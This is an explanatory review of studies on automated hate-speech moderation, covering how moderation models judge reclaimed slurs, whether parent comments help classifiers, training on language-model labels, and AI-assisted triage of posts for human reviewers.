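In a November 2026 audit, Chance and Chang tested language models on posts whose meaning depends on the sender. Eight systems judged the 300 posts in the IYKYK corpus. The researchers paired each moderation system with a general-purpose model and used Perspective as a baseline.

| Developer of the moderation system | Moderation system | General-purpose model |
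|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o |
| Meta | LlamaGuard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Google | ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 9B |
| Allen Institute for AI | WildGuard | WildLlama 7B |

These systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current models perform. They are still relevant to platforms that run older or smaller models to save money.

For each post, the researchers compared the system's answer, reclaimed or derogatory, with the majority vote of annotators from the community concerned. Over all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and they did so only after the researchers gave them definitions.

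WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots, so tweets are an unusual input. Three of the moderation systems can't label a post "reclaimed". Chance and Chang counted their warnings as "derogatory", although a system might flag a post for another reason.

They suggest that the systems may recognise the language of dominant groups better than that of Black communities. Another possible explanation is that the labels are unreliable, because the annotators hardly agreed on which uses were reclaimed, least of all for the n-word. With so little agreement, the majority vote of five or so people is partly chance, and even an excellent system couldn't match it often. The audit can't separate the two explanations.

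The researchers then gave the systems that accept instructions a second prompt with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The F1 score for reclaimed posts rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Among the models that explained their answers, the explanations changed more consistently than the scores did, and every important word from the definitions became common in them, whichever label the model chose. For the n-word, "reclamatory" was the most distinctive word in explanations of why a post was derogatory.

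This makes sense if the missing information is about the sender. A definition that mentions "camaraderie" among members of a group describes what would make the post reclaimed, but not whether the sender belongs to the group. The model can repeat the definition in its explanation without being able to tell whether it applies. ShieldGemma gave no explanations, but its average estimate that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also miss more real insults.

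The second prompt for the models that answered in words also told them to assume that the sender belonged to the community. The annotators had received that instruction, but the first prompt left it out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the models the same question as the annotators. The F1 gains are also too large to dismiss, so the claim that definitions change reasons more than decisions fits some of these models better than others.

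### Whether the parent comment helps a trained classifier

A classifier can gain much from parent comments only if the annotators saw them, because otherwise the labels don't depend on them. The annotators saw them in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, November 2026). The dataset has 7,388 English and Danish replies with the texts they answer. The researchers trained four small, older-style language models as classifiers, once on the reply alone and once on both texts.

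They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a test set contains 100 hateful posts and a classifier flags 120 posts, 66 of which are hateful, the classifier's precision is 0.55, its recall is 0.66 and its F1 is 0.60. A classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, because its precision would be low.

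The best classifier's average F1 across three tasks was 81.6% without the parent comment and 82.0% with it. The tasks were detecting hate speech, detecting constructive speech, and deciding whether the reply agrees with its parent. The table also gives the F1 for hateful replies alone.

| Model | Average, reply only | Average, with parent | Hateful replies, reply only | Hateful replies, with parent |
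|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 81.6% | 82.0% | 65% | 67% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 81.3% | 81.6% | 63% | 62% |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 80.6% | 78.6% | 58% | 53% |
| mmBERT-base | 79.0% | 79.3% | 55% | 37% |

Context improved the detection of hateful replies for only one model and made it much worse for mmBERT. A difference of 0.4 points could be due to chance, since the researchers compared the versions on only about 1,480 replies.

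A small average gain can hide a large gain on the posts that need context. Suppose 5% of posts need the parent comment, and seeing it raises accuracy on them from 50% to 80%. (Accuracy, the share of correct answers, keeps the arithmetic simple.) That adds only 1.5 percentage points to overall accuracy. If the longer input also lowers accuracy on the other 95% of posts by 1.2 points, the net gain is 1.5 − 1.14, or 0.36 points. But the average could also rise that much without a large gain on the posts that need context. Dencker and colleagues don't report separate results for replies that need their parent comment, so we can't tell from their averages which happened.

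Other studies found larger gains. *Context Matters* (2025) reports that four classifiers detected abusive replies substantially better when they also used features of the parent tweet. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* describes a study in which news headlines and earlier comments raised F1 by 2 points for yes-or-no decisions and by 6 points for choices among several classes. In another study, earlier replies added 6 points when the task was to identify whom a comment attacked. Context may help more with this task because the conversation often names the group that a reply calls "they".

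### Training on a model's labels

Language models can also replace human annotators in labelling the training data for a smaller classifier. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and model labels for German TikTok comments on political parties' accounts. Six crowd workers and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, judged whether comments were hostile to immigrants.

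Labeling all 25,974 comments in the pool with GPT-5.2 cost $28, while 3,800 human labels for training cost $316. The larger set of GPT labels produced the better classifier for three of the four base models tested, raising macro F1 from 0.726 to 0.771 for one of them. The result also held when the researchers scored the classifiers against soft labels. But the human annotators and GPT-5.2 all judged the comments without the TikTok videos they responded to, so a better score means closer agreement with people who also lacked that context.

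Both people and models first answered whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant when given a single combined question, but 34%, close to the human rate, when given two. Splitting the question helped the model distinguish hostility from criticism of a policy, but it didn't help with comments on border control, which GPT-5.2 flagged 49 percentage points more often than people did.

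Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, and with Qwen's labels, 21% to 39% did, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A platform that had people review only the posts below 90% confidence would miss these errors. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, because the classifiers trained on model labels had more than six times as many examples.

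A classifier trained on human labels can still be confident about a borderline post. One comment says that "we" take people as they are and not as they should be, then adds an emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a term for a dominant national culture that immigrants should adopt. The writer could be mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate. Classifiers trained on all three sources assigned the wrong label, with confidence between 88% and 94%.

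### Which posts to send to people

Platforms can send reviewers the posts a classifier labels with low confidence, or those with the highest hate scores. Tonneau and colleagues examined the second approach in a study of hate speech enforcement on Twitter. They found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their one-day sample were still online five months later.

The automatic classifiers could not find most of the hateful tweets at any cut-off without also flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging far too many tweets overall. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were rude but attacked no protected group, and others quoted hate speech or depended on context.

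But the classifiers ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average rate of 0.29%, 100,000 tweets would include 290 hateful ones, and reviewers who read the 3,200 with the highest scores would find about 145 of them. They would read about 22 tweets for each hateful one they found, compared with 345 if they picked tweets at random.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which AI sorts tweets for human review, with three reviewers per tweet and priority for tweets that are already getting attention. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, this system would prevent about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They conclude that platforms could afford to use AI for sorting and leave the decisions to people. They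 assumed that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, and their hate labels came from annotators who saw only the text. Real reviewers could do better on borderline tweets if the platform showed them the thread.

The high-score queue catches likely hate, while the low-confidence queue catches posts near the cut-off. Neither is likely to include a post that looks harmless alone, such as "The new neighbour is Romanian" in reply to a question about stolen bikes. If a model confidently mistakes a reclaimed slur for hate, the post may reach the high-score queue but not the low-confidence one. Chance and Chang therefore recommend human review for whole categories of posts whose meaning depends on the sender, whatever score a model gives them.

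Yue and Vance propose Threadsafe, a method for researchers that uses a model's scores to choose which comments people should label. It favours comments that are hard to predict and have a large effect on the trend under study, then uses the human labels to correct the model's estimate. It also draws at least a tenth of each later batch at random, so comments the model misclassifies with high confidence can still reach a person. In their simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend in the news comments. Those labels came from raters who had seen each comment alone, so the method corrects the model towards the raters' reading, which may differ from what the writer meant.
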